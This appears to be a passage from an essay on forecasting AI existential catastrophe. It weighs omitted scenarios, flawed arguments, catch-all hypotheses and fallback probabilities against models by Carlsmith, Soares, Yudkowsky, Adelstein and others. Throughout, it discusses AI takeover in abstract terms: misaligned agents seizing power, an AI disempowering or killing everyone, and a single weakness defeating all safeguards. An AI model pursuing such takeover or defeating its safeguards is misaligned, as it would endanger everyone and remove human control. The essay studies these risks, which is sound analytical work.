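For a list of things that must go right, such as Soares's, the correction lowers the estimated risk instead of raising it, but only if meeting every condition guarantees survival. If his list of sixteen conditions had missed a seventeenth, humanity could meet all sixteen and still be ruined, so the product of their probabilities might overstate the chance of survival. Carlsmith's chain avoids the equivalent problem because its last premise is the catastrophe itself.

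The formula that Cappelen and colleagues build from four survival stories looks like Carlsmith's, but adding a fifth way to survive would lower their estimate of the risk. Their figure is therefore an upper bound if each of the four stories is enough for survival. If AI could destroy humanity without ever becoming extremely powerful, a technical plateau would not be enough, and the model would also be missing a route to destruction. The direction of the correction for omitted scenarios thus depends on whether the listed conditions guarantee catastrophe or are necessary for it. If neither is true, some omissions can raise the estimate and others can lower it.

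### Guessing the size of what is missing

An allowance for omitted routes is only useful if people can judge roughly how much a model omits. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a 1978 test of this ability that used a fault tree for a car that won't start. One group of college students saw a tree with six branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. A seventh category covered all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each.

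Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The experimenters told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover all the possibilities. A student who noticed the missing branches should have added their share to "all other problems".

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "All other", full tree | "All other", shortened tree | What it should have been |
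|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column is the total share that people with the full tree gave to the removed branches and "all other". This comparison tests consistency, since nobody compared the answers with repair records. Most of the missing share went to the branches still visible. In the first group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people with a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

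Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into the last category, compared with 16% for the students who saw the same tree. But their estimate was still only half the correct figure, and only 29 mechanics took part, including those who saw the full tree.

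A follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), compares three explanations. People may not think of causes that the tree leaves out (availability). They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so file it under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). The experiment found that availability broadly threatens estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity makes the problem worse in some conditions.

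A reader of Carlsmith's report can reasonably trust that he would have given a major route to catastrophe its own premise. Availability bias is more worrying, because it affects the author too. Carlsmith estimated a percentage point or two for "all other problems" just after writing a long report on the named ones.

In the car experiments, people gave small figures whether a little was missing or a lot, so a small allowance is weak evidence that the list is nearly complete. The experiments don't show that his allowance is too small, because the students with the full tree also gave a small figure and may have been right. Someone working from Soares's list would probably make the same mistake in the other direction and underestimate the ways to survive that he doesn't mention.

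### How nuclear engineers treat gaps

A route to catastrophe that the model omits can add more risk than all the routes it includes. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An analyst who gave each system a 1% chance of failing when needed and treated the failures as independent would have put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 10 billion. If there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire that disabled them all, the true figure would be about a million times higher.

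Nuclear regulators use the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about contributors to risk that a model does not include. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) sets out how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission deals with uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), the large models of event trees and fault trees that engineers build for power plants. It lists completeness uncertainty alongside parameter uncertainty and model uncertainty.

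Analysts know about some of these gaps. A plant may have no earthquake analysis, or no model of accidents during a shutdown. Analysts may leave out fires started by earthquakes because they have limited resources and expect these fires to add negligible risk. They usually leave out ageing equipment and the way an organisation is run, because there is no agreed way to model them. Other gaps are unknown to them.

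For a known gap, engineers can extend the model or do a bounding analysis, which uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to find the most that the missing item could add. If even that amount is too small to affect the decision, they can leave the item out. Drouin and colleagues point out that this works only for known gaps. For unknown ones, they rely on safety margins and a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action instead of trying to include the unknown in the total.

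A forecaster can also use the bounding method for some of the routes Carlsmith omits. The scientific-curiosity route can add at most 13 percentage points, which is the probability, on his figures, that APS systems are feasible but there are no strong incentives to build them. If even a pessimist would put the chance of catastrophe in such a world at no more than 10%, the route adds at most 1.3 points. The route through systems that fall short of the APS definition has no similar limit, because people could build such systems in almost any future.

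The other half of the engineers' approach, the safety margin, is harder to apply here. Someone deciding whether a plant is safe enough can demand a calculated risk well below the limit, but that doesn't help someone who has been asked for a probability.

### When the argument itself is flawed

So far the model has been right about the routes it lists. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what follows if it may not be. Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. They argue that nobody should simply adopt this figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe, A for the claim that the argument is sound, and ¬A for the claim that it isn't. Then

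P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A).

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. In the example, this is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so its chance of being flawed is set at one in a thousand. The catastrophe seems very unlikely even if the argument is flawed, so that probability is also set at one in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

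The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a catastrophe impossible. It sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) may still be above zero. An author can reduce the problem by offering a second argument in case the first fails. But Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for its own failure, since that would require a further argument about the first.

An obvious objection is that doubt about an argument should make people less certain, not more worried. Ord and colleagues accept this as a general point. Their correction goes upwards because they chose cases where the stated risk is so tiny that practically any alternative is higher. For extremely high estimates, they say, the same doubt would bring the figure down. Rearranging the equation shows why:

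P(X) − P(X | A) = P(¬A) × [P(X | ¬A) − P(X | A)].

The correction is positive if catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and negative if it is less likely. For a stated risk of one in a billion, the correction is almost certainly positive, but for Carlsmith's 5.1% it could be positive or negative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that his argument is flawed. If the chance of catastrophe in that case is 1%, the total falls to 4.3%, and if it is 20%, the total rises to 8.1%.

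Ord and colleagues also say that the correction hardly matters for moderate risks, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. This example assumes that the argument has a very small chance of being flawed, which is reasonable for some calculations in physics, but few people would consider it reasonable for a six-step forecast about AI in 2070.

### Theory, model and calculation

To make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Write T, M and C for the claims that each part is good enough. Then

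P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C).

The last factor needs no condition, because whether someone did the sums correctly doesn't depend on whether the theory was right. They ask only that a theory or model be adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features as precisely as the purpose requires. Newton's mechanics, for example, is false but adequate for many jobs.

They give an example of each kind of failure. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside, so his theory was inadequate. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because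 one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

Carlsmith's calculation only multiplies six numbers, so little can go wrong there, and most of the doubt must lie elsewhere. Thorstad challenges the theory when he objects to the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek power. Another objection, that takeover could skip the stage of a trillion dollars in damage, challenges the model.

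A forecaster who applies the equation to Carlsmith's figure also has to avoid counting the same doubt twice. Carlsmith says that his picture feels like "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussed. He also worries that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are unusually concerned about it. He tried to reflect these doubts in his six probabilities, so the 5% already includes part of the chance that the argument is flawed. Omitted routes could also be counted twice. The forecaster can add an allowance for them to the product or count them among the ways the argument could be flawed, but she shouldn't do both.

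Finding a flaw doesn't always change the conclusion much. Ord and colleagues describe a particle accelerator that ran for five years, justified by a faulty safety argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions have never destroyed the Earth, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Two researchers corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, compared with the original limit of one in 500 million.

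Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. For example, a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments that the machine would not make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would vanish at once. Second, if those theories are wrong, the black hole would be more dangerous than any that cosmic rays might make only if it lost its electric charge quickly, and known physics suggests that it couldn't. Third, if that is wrong too, the black hole would either grow too slowly to matter or belong to a type that would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million.

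Carlsmith's shorter version doesn't give this kind of protection, because a flaw in one version is likely to be in the other too.

Ord and colleagues also apply the equation to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion risk still rises to about one in ten million. Almost all of that total comes from the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million.

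### Failed attempts that change later stages

Some flaws are hard to see in a diagram with a yes or no at each stage. Grossi borrows the term "option uncertainty" for doubt about what an option would lead to, and applies it to the four survival stories. In that model, a ban on powerful AI either succeeds or fails. But trying and failing to keep a ban may leave the world in a different state than never trying.

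In Grossi's scenario, an alarming incident leads people to push for a ban, and AI research loses its funding. Powerful AI still arrives, but more slowly and mostly through self-improvement. Researchers have fallen behind by then, so their oversight methods are out of date. Grossi compares this with nuclear power, where accidents may have discouraged the research that would have produced safer reactors. In a second, more fanciful scenario, an AI learns from the historical record that humanity tried to prevent its existence and concludes that people are a threat.

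The model can accommodate this if the forecaster estimates oversight's chance of working more carefully. Suppose each of the other three layers has a 50% chance of working. Oversight also has a 50% chance if nobody has attempted a ban, but only 30% after a failed attempt. If she thinks the two histories are equally likely, she should give oversight a 40% chance, which raises the probability of destruction from 6.25% to 7.5%. But a failed ban could also give researchers more time to work on oversight, and the diagram doesn't show which effect is larger. If a failed ban instead raised oversight's chance to 70%, the probability of destruction would fall to 5%.

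### The catch-all hypothesis

Grossi uses "state-space uncertainty" to mean doubt about whether a list of possibilities is complete. The usual remedy is to add a "catch-all" entry for the case where none of the others is true. Philosophers who study how evidence supports theories have argued for decades about how to handle the catch-all.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with the example of a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. Each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. This result is about three million times as likely if the kitchen is careless as if it is careful, so if those are her only hypotheses, she should be almost certain that it is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips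 may be contaminated, which would make every test positive.

If she began with only two hypotheses, their probabilities added up to 100%, so contaminated strips had a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. A catch-all avoids this by reserving some probability for hypotheses she hasn't thought of. When she thinks of a new one, she can "shave off" part of the reserve for it, as the philosopher John Earman puts it, without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses.

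It is still unclear how large the reserve should be and what it predicts. The careless-kitchen hypothesis implies a probability of about 0.03% for five positive tests. "Something else is going on" implies no definite probability, because it includes contaminated strips, which make five positives certain, strips that never react, which make them impossible, and everything nobody has thought of.

Suppose the inspector gives the catch-all 1% at the start and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens. After five positives, the catch-all's probability would rise to 98% if it made that result certain, rise to 66% if it made all 32 possible sequences of results equally likely, and fall to zero if it ruled that result out. Her final opinion depends almost entirely on the probability of five positives under the catch-all, which isn't specified.

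For this reason the philosopher Abner Shimony advised in 1970 against giving the catch-all any numerical probability, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. They offer two ways to do without one. In the "vocal" version, the inspector uses symbols for the catch-all's unknown probability and predictions, and carries them through her calculations. In the "silent" version, she states every probability on the assumption that one of her explicit hypotheses is true. Either way, she can still say that the careless kitchen is three million times as probable as the careful one, but not how probable the careless kitchen is overall.

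*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the proposal loses a standard guarantee that a Bayesian's predictions will come to match those of the true hypothesis as evidence accumulates. A modified version of the proposal keeps a form of this guarantee. The guarantee matters less for AI catastrophe because there will be no long run of cases to learn from.

Grossi doubts that anyone can put a number on a catch-all for AI either. Inventors have often failed to foresee what their technology would do. The steam engine was first developed to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. So there is little basis for guessing how many ways of surviving powerful AI are still unlisted, or how they would affect the listed ones.

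To show how unstable the answer is, Grossi starts with the four survival layers at 50% each, which give a 6.25% probability of destruction. Adding a fifth layer for all other survival stories, also at 50%, cuts this to 3.1%. If the fifth layer turns out to contain four separate stories at 50% each, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the fifth layer a number or even a range, and probably none for the risk of destruction.

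That goes too far, because the drop to 0.39% comes from giving 50% to every item on a list, however finely someone has divided it. A forecaster who meant 50% to cover all other survival stories together would have to give each of the four added stories about 16%, and her total would stay at 3.1%. An extra way to survive can only lower the risk, so if the four original figures stand, the probability of destruction lies between zero and 6.25%. Grossi's example does establish that indifference can't determine where in that range her estimate should fall.

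The same method works for the forecaster with three rival structures, whose mixture came to 19%. Suppose she now gives a 20% weight to "none of these" and shrinks the other weights in proportion. The three structures then contribute 15 percentage points to her total. That total would be 15% if catastrophe were impossible under "none of these" and 35% if it were certain. She can report that range, or follow the silent version and say the risk is 19% if one of her three structures is adequate. To give a single overall probability, she has to decide how likely catastrophe is if all three are wrong.

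## How likely is catastrophe if the model is wrong?

The fallback probability is the probability of catastrophe if the model is wrong. The forecaster with three structures gave "none of these" a 20% weight, so her total probability of catastrophe is the 15.3% from those structures plus a fifth of the fallback probability.

| Fallback probability | Her total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.5% |
| 19.1% | 19.1% |
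| 50% | 25.3% |
| 90% | 33.3% |

Her models gave a combined estimate of 19.1%. The equation from Ord and colleagues implies that doubting the models lowers her estimate if the probability of catastrophe when they are wrong is below 19.1%, and raises it if that probability is above 19.1%.

Carlsmith's model is wrong if its stages misdescribe how a catastrophe would come about. It may still be a good model if one of its premises turns out to be false. For example, one premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, but the model also allows for a future without them.

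### Most stories of doom are false

The case for a low fallback starts with how rarely detailed predictions come true. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who has long been sceptical of AI catastrophe scenarios, opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project. An AI called Consensus-1 spends about three months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the scenario less likely, though also easier to picture.

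Thorstad makes a more general argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025), where he criticises the case for longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future should be a moral priority. That case relies on strong claims, including that AI poses a significant existential risk in the near term. He thinks these claims are implausible to begin with and that nobody has given enough evidence for them. The "nontrivial probability gambit" is to reply that a claim surely has, say, a 1% chance of being true, and that 1% is enough when so many future lives are at stake.

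Thorstad objects that anyone can invent high-stakes claims. His example is the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He says he would probably put the chance of this below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless rival claims about the long-term future, and at most 100 mutually exclusive claims can each have a probability of 1% or more, so nearly all of them must have less. Thorstad concludes that a strong claim has a trivial probability until someone argues for it.

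The fallback probability need not be near zero, even if the model's failure leaves catastrophe as one unsupported claim among many. "Existential catastrophe" covers a great many stories, and a thousand mutually exclusive stories with a probability of 0.02% each add up to 20%. Any detailed story in which humanity flourishes is just as improbable. David Mathers, who commented on Thorstad's essay, compares the prediction that there will be cars on Mars in 2120 with the prediction that there will be a crate-stacking humanoid robot there nicknamed Carol. Thorstad's argument works against detailed predictions like the second.

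It also works better against his main target, the "time of perils" hypothesis. In the versions he criticises, existential risk is 10–20% this century, will fall by a factor of at least 10,000 within a few centuries, and will then stay low for a million years or more. A catastrophe by 2070 does not require risk to fall or stay low.

Thorstad quotes a remark about 1% by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who replied that the number was only an illustration. Chappell was warning against the "best model fallacy", in which people pick the model most likely to be true and then calculate as if it were certain. He also objected to treating Thorstad's sense of what is implausible as the default that others must argue against. Still, Chappell's argument works with any probability that isn't negligible, so a fallback of 1% would satisfy him. That fallback would lower the forecaster's total to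 15.5%.

Mathers offers a better reason for optimism, though he was discussing whether risk could stay low in the long run. People generally don't want humanity to die out, and they will probably keep trying to prevent it. This reason holds whatever the models got wrong, unless they overestimated people's ability to prevent it.

### Does radical uncertainty favour safety?

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of printing knew what it would lead to. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely". He calls existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than success, so people who try to reason about the future from scratch become more pessimistic the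 longer they talk.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody has any idea what will happen, things will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it was going to do, but this would hardly be reassuring. Alexander wasn't sure what the strongest version of Cowen's argument would be, so he tried three.

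One approach relies on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Perhaps there have been a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture, and none has killed everyone. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human-like species has also succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and each time the earlier species died out. Base rates therefore suggest a risk of about 0% or about 100%, depending on which set of events is used.

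Small samples don't justify quite such extreme figures. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one to the number of events and two to the number of cases. It gives 1 in 102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13 in 14, or about 93%, for the species. The forecaster's total would be 15.5% with the inventions as the fallback and 33.9% with the species. Both comparisons have obvious faults. Earlier inventions could not make plans of their own, and people can only count inventions that humanity survived. When one species gradually evolves into another, the new species has not killed the old one. Alexander argues that choosing between such comparisons takes as much reasoning as any other approach to the question.

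Another version of the argument relies on counting possibilities. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium, or they might have died long ago. If there are 100 possibilities and the aliens kill everyone in only one, the risk would be 1%, and adding 100 harmless possibilities would halve it. Alexander objects that the possibilities are not equally specific or equally likely. This version is the closest to Cowen's words, especially his line about specific scenarios, which Alexander doesn't quote. It also repeats the mistake of treating catastrophe as a single scenario.

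In the last version, anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus spread between people, before anyone had studied the question. Cowen doesn't go this far, since he accepts that a catastrophe is possible.

Cowen doesn't quite conclude that everything will be fine, either. He expects AI to do a lot of harm but even more good, and he has funded some work on alignment. He wants to go ahead partly because he thinks the long stability most Americans have known is ending anyway. That is an argument about what to do, and it gives no fallback probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is also agnostic, but his uncertainty has led him to take the risk more seriously. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular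 position. He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried to be and the stakes are so high.

A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* also objects that some of a technology's immediate effects may be predictable even when its distant ones are not. Engineers can tell that a reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. This is a good reason not to dismiss models of AI risk, but it doesn't help estimate the risk if those models are wrong.

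Cowen's remark about destruction is more useful. People in the 1450s could not have described how printing would help bring about modern science, but it did. So failing to see how AI could turn out well is only weak evidence that it will turn out badly.

### A good future as a narrow target

Yudkowsky and Soares think ignorance makes failure more likely. In a dialogue by Yudkowsky on MIRI's website, one character wants to reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it, and asks for proof that this won't work. Another admits she has none, because realistic calculations are too hard. But she says even her highly simplified calculations suggest that the craft would miss, and that real-world complications won't make the Moon easier to hit.

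For AI, the target is a set of goals that would leave people alive and in charge of their future. Soares's view that nearly all futures end in ruin unless a long list of things goes right rests on the same idea. Aaronson, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarises Yudkowsky's warning as an AI that kills everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with". The AI doesn't have to hate people, because almost any goal would lead to the same result. A commenter on *Transcript*, a record of one of Yudkowsky's podcast appearances, argues that errors in the models offer little hope, because surviving advanced AI is like solving an engineering problem, which doesn't get solved by turning out to be stranger than expected.

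In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that he was certainly wrong about something, but that it would be surprising if the error made the problem easier. He compared this to building a first rocket, where no one expects a mistake to make it fly twice as high on half the fuel.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the probability of doom at around 5%, replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the rocket analogy puts Yudkowsky in the wrong role. If the engineer who says a rocket will work has made a mistake, the rocket is less likely to work. Pope thinks Yudkowsky is more like an outside critic who says it will fail, and a mistake by the critic makes success more likely. On his view, someone whose arguments all point to doom should, on average, become less confident of doom on learning that one of them is wrong.

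Pope allows one exception. Suppose Yudkowsky gave humanity a one in a million chance of survival before considering any arguments, and the arguments raised it to one in 10,000. If one of those arguments failed, he should become more pessimistic. So the estimate to fall back on depends on what a person would believe without the model. If Yudkowsky's detailed arguments raised his probability of catastrophe from 60% to 99%, their failure should return it to about 60%. The narrow-target argument would have to justify that 60% by itself.

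The narrow-target argument has to assume a good deal about AI. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the usual argument for AI risk before listing its gaps. According to that argument, superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed, and the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad as an empty universe, partly because useful goals that wouldn't lead to extinction seem hard to find. Many sceptics reject these premises. If a model of AI risk failed because advanced AI doesn't pursue goals in this way, the narrow-target argument would fail too and could not support a high fallback.

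Pope also disputes the size of the target. Yudkowsky pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny part of it. Pope replies that engineers don't pick minds at random from the sphere. He argues that few learning methods work well, that the successful ones have much in common with the brain, and that developers train AI mostly on human writing. He therefore expects realistic AI systems to occupy a small region fairly close to people. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges argues more generally that the size of a space doesn't determine whether a search will succeed. For example, a climber can reach the top of a hill in a vast landscape if a continuous slope leads up to it.

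These replies show that counting possible goals is not enough, but they don't show that training will produce good ones. Pope's evidence came from systems such as GPT-4, and a system can resemble people in many ways and still have the wrong goals. The forecaster might give the narrow-target picture a 30% chance of being right if her models are wrong. If she puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% if that picture is right and 5% otherwise, her fallback estimate is about 30%.

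The low and high views each treat one outcome as the default and the other as requiring a special combination of circumstances. Thorstad and Cowen think catastrophe requires that combination, while Yudkowsky and Soares think survival does. The same disagreement separates models that are conjunctive for catastrophe from models that are conjunctive for survival, so it remains even if we suppose that every model is wrong.

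### Fifty per cent by indifference

A commenter on *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast* liked the idea that someone without a good detailed model has to choose which space to spread their uncertainty over. Doom looks almost certain if they spread it evenly over possible goals, but the probability is 50% if they spread it over two answers, yes and no.

Alexander argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a yes-or-no question should put the probability at 50%. For example, a person who has never heard the words "bloxors" or "greeblic" has no reason to favour yes over no when asked whether bloxors are greeblic. His own estimate for AI catastrophe was 33% because he didn't consider himself totally uncertain. Pinker reports that Alexander has elsewhere said one in five.

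Catastrophe is a harder case than bloxors because people know what the word means and can divide the alternatives in many ways. The table gives every listed outcome the same probability.

| Possible outcomes | Catastrophic | Fallback | Forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1 of 2 | 50% | 25.3% |
| AI takes over; AI stays obedient and people use it well; AI has good goals of its own; AI progress stalls | 1 of 4 | 25% | 20.3% |
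| Extinction; permanent disempowerment; permanent collapse of civilisation; none of these | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30.3% |

Someone could also treat every number of survivors from zero to 8 billion as equally likely, which would make the probability of extinction about one in 8 billion. None of these people knows more about AI than the others. The rule can even produce inconsistent probabilities. A person who feels totally uncertain about extinction, a permanent AI dictatorship and a flourishing future would give each a 50% chance, though at most one of them can happen.

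Ignorance justifies a probability of 50% when two possibilities are truly symmetric. *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses two examples connected with the philosopher Adam Elga. Hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but even and odd are so alike that about 50% is reasonable. In the other example, a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There is no obvious probability that the next object will be toothpaste.

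The fallback is more like the stranger's bag. Some philosophers would respond to such evidence with a range, perhaps 10% to 80%, instead of a single number. With that range as her fallback, the forecaster's total would be between 17.3% and 31.3%. This range is much narrower than the fallback's because she gives the fallback only a fifth of the weight. If she thought her models were as likely to be wrong as right, her total would range from 14.6% to 49.6%.

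### Why did the model fail?

The formula uses the probability of catastrophe given that a particular model has failed, and the forecaster still knows everything else she knew before. The low, high and middle views are instead all estimates suited to ignorance about AI in general. The right probability also depends on how the model failed. For example, a list of conditions for survival may include unnecessary conditions or omit necessary ones.

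She can therefore estimate the fallback by asking what might have gone wrong. The numbers below are only illustrative and are for the case where all three of her structures have failed.

| Main reason for the failure | Probability, given failure | Probability of catastrophe in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI levels off before it becomes dangerous | 30% | 1% | 0.3 points |
| AI becomes powerful but doesn't pursue goals in the way the models assume | 30% | 5% | 1.5 points |
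| There is an easier route to takeover that the models omit | 20% | 40% | 8.0 points |
| One weakness can defeat safeguards that the models treat as separate | 20% | 70% | 14.0 points |
| Fallback probability | 100% | | 23.8% |

With this fallback, her total is 20.0%, slightly higher than her initial 19.1%. She would lower her probability of catastrophe to 1% if she later learned that her models had failed because AI had levelled off, and raise it to 70% if she learned that one weakness could defeat every safeguard.

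Readers can dispute each row in a way that they can't dispute a bare fallback. For example, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accepts that AI progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument that it will do so at any particular point, such as just below human ability. Someone who agrees will want a positive reason before giving the first row most of the weight.

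She may also want a row for reasons she hasn't thought of, which will need its own fallback. If that row takes a tenth of the 20% weight on "none of these", changing its chance of catastrophe from 0% to 100% adds only two percentage points to her total. If she has badly underestimated what is missing, as the people who saw the shortened fault trees did, and the row should take half the weight, the same change adds ten points.

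## Are confident estimates pulled toward the middle?

A forecaster who is 80% sure her model is adequate should give 80% of the weight to the model's figure and 20% to the fallback probability. The table shows the results for three model figures and three fallback probabilities.

| Model's figure | Fallback 1% | Fallback 10% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 6.0% | 14.0% |
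| 99% | 79.4% | 81.2% | 89.2% |

Every estimate moves a fifth of the way to the fallback. The 5% estimate rises to 14% if the fallback is 50%, but falls to 4.2%, further from the middle, if the fallback is 1%.

Very confident estimates can change the most. With a 10% fallback, an estimate of 0.1% rises about twentyfold, although that is only two percentage points. An estimate of 99% falls to 81%, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 1% to 19%. As Ord and colleagues point out, doubt lowers very high estimates and raises very low ones. The two shifts are the same size only if the fallback is 50%, in which case 1% rises to 10.8% and 99% falls to 89.2%.

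A forecaster can also work backwards from the total she wants to defend. With a 50% fallback, to reach a total of 95% she must give her model a weight of at least 90%, even if the model's estimate is 100%. If its estimate is 99%, she needs a weight of about 92%. The next table shows the lowest sufficient weight for model estimates of 100% and 0%.

| Fallback | Weight needed for a total of 95% or more (model says 100%) | Weight needed for a total of 5% or less (model says 0%) |
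|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Any |
| 10% | 94% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 50% | 94% |

Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely even if her model is wrong can therefore keep a low overall estimate with a model she only half believes. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% if her model is wrong can likewise keep a high overall estimate.

### Confidence inside and outside an argument

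In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander (2010) separates the probability an argument gives from the probability a person should hold after hearing it. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. The chance that the model has a flaw, such as a programming bug, is far higher than one in a billion, as with the scientific report that Ord and colleagues imagine.

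Alexander answers the objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the figure too low. He argues that the model's evidence raised the probability from 50%, so a flaw in that evidence should move it back. He adds in a footnote that the starting probability for incumbents is really much higher, around 90% in Congress. If there is a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the incumbent's chance of winning is 99.5% with a starting point of 50% and 99.9% with a starting point of 90%.

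In another of his examples, Bob has one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to suspect it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else. The fallback estimate is therefore also one in a billion, so doubt about the model doesn't change Bob's estimated chance of winning.

Alexander also points out that a single argument can move an estimate only so far, depending on how much one trusts the argument. People debating whether the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the world had put the risk as low as 1 in 10²⁵, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. Someone who is 99% sure of that argument can use it to cut their risk estimate by a factor of a hundred at most. At 80%, the largest possible cut is a factor of five, so a 10% fallback leaves at least a 2% risk, however tiny the model's own figure is.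 Likewise, with a 50% fallback, an argument for doom trusted at 80% can't bring the estimated chance of survival below 10%.

### Adelstein's 2.6%

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, got his estimate of 2.6% from five stages. Harms went over the stages with him to check what each one meant.

| Stage | Probability, given the earlier stages |
|---|---|
| People build AI agents that could decide to seize power | 90% |
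| Ordinary training does not align them | 30% |
| Better alignment methods do not fix this | 30% |
| No frightening incident leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

He sets no deadline and counts only disasters caused by misaligned AI. He puts the chance of a comparable disaster from people misusing AI at around 8%.

Adelstein has pointed out that uncertainty tends to raise a low estimate. Suppose someone whose estimate was 1% now gives a 90% chance that 1% is right, an 8% chance that the right figure is zero, and a 2% chance that it is 30%. She thinks 1% is more likely to be too high than too low, yet her total rises to 1.5%, because the right figure could be only one point lower but 29 points higher. Adelstein also asks whether he is confident, at odds of 10 to 1, that the researcher Carl Shulman's estimate of 20% is unreasonable.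 Even at those odds, Shulman's figure would get a weight of one in eleven, which would raise Adelstein's total to 4.2%.

He stays near 2.6% anyway. He is wary of deferring to worried people, since anyone who had done that with other existential risks would have a poor record by now. He also finds that people with high estimates of AI risk tend to hold unusual views on other subjects. These are sensible reasons to give the high estimates a small weight. But he also argues that an outside view of each step leaves many of the steps very uncertain, so the total will still come out near his.

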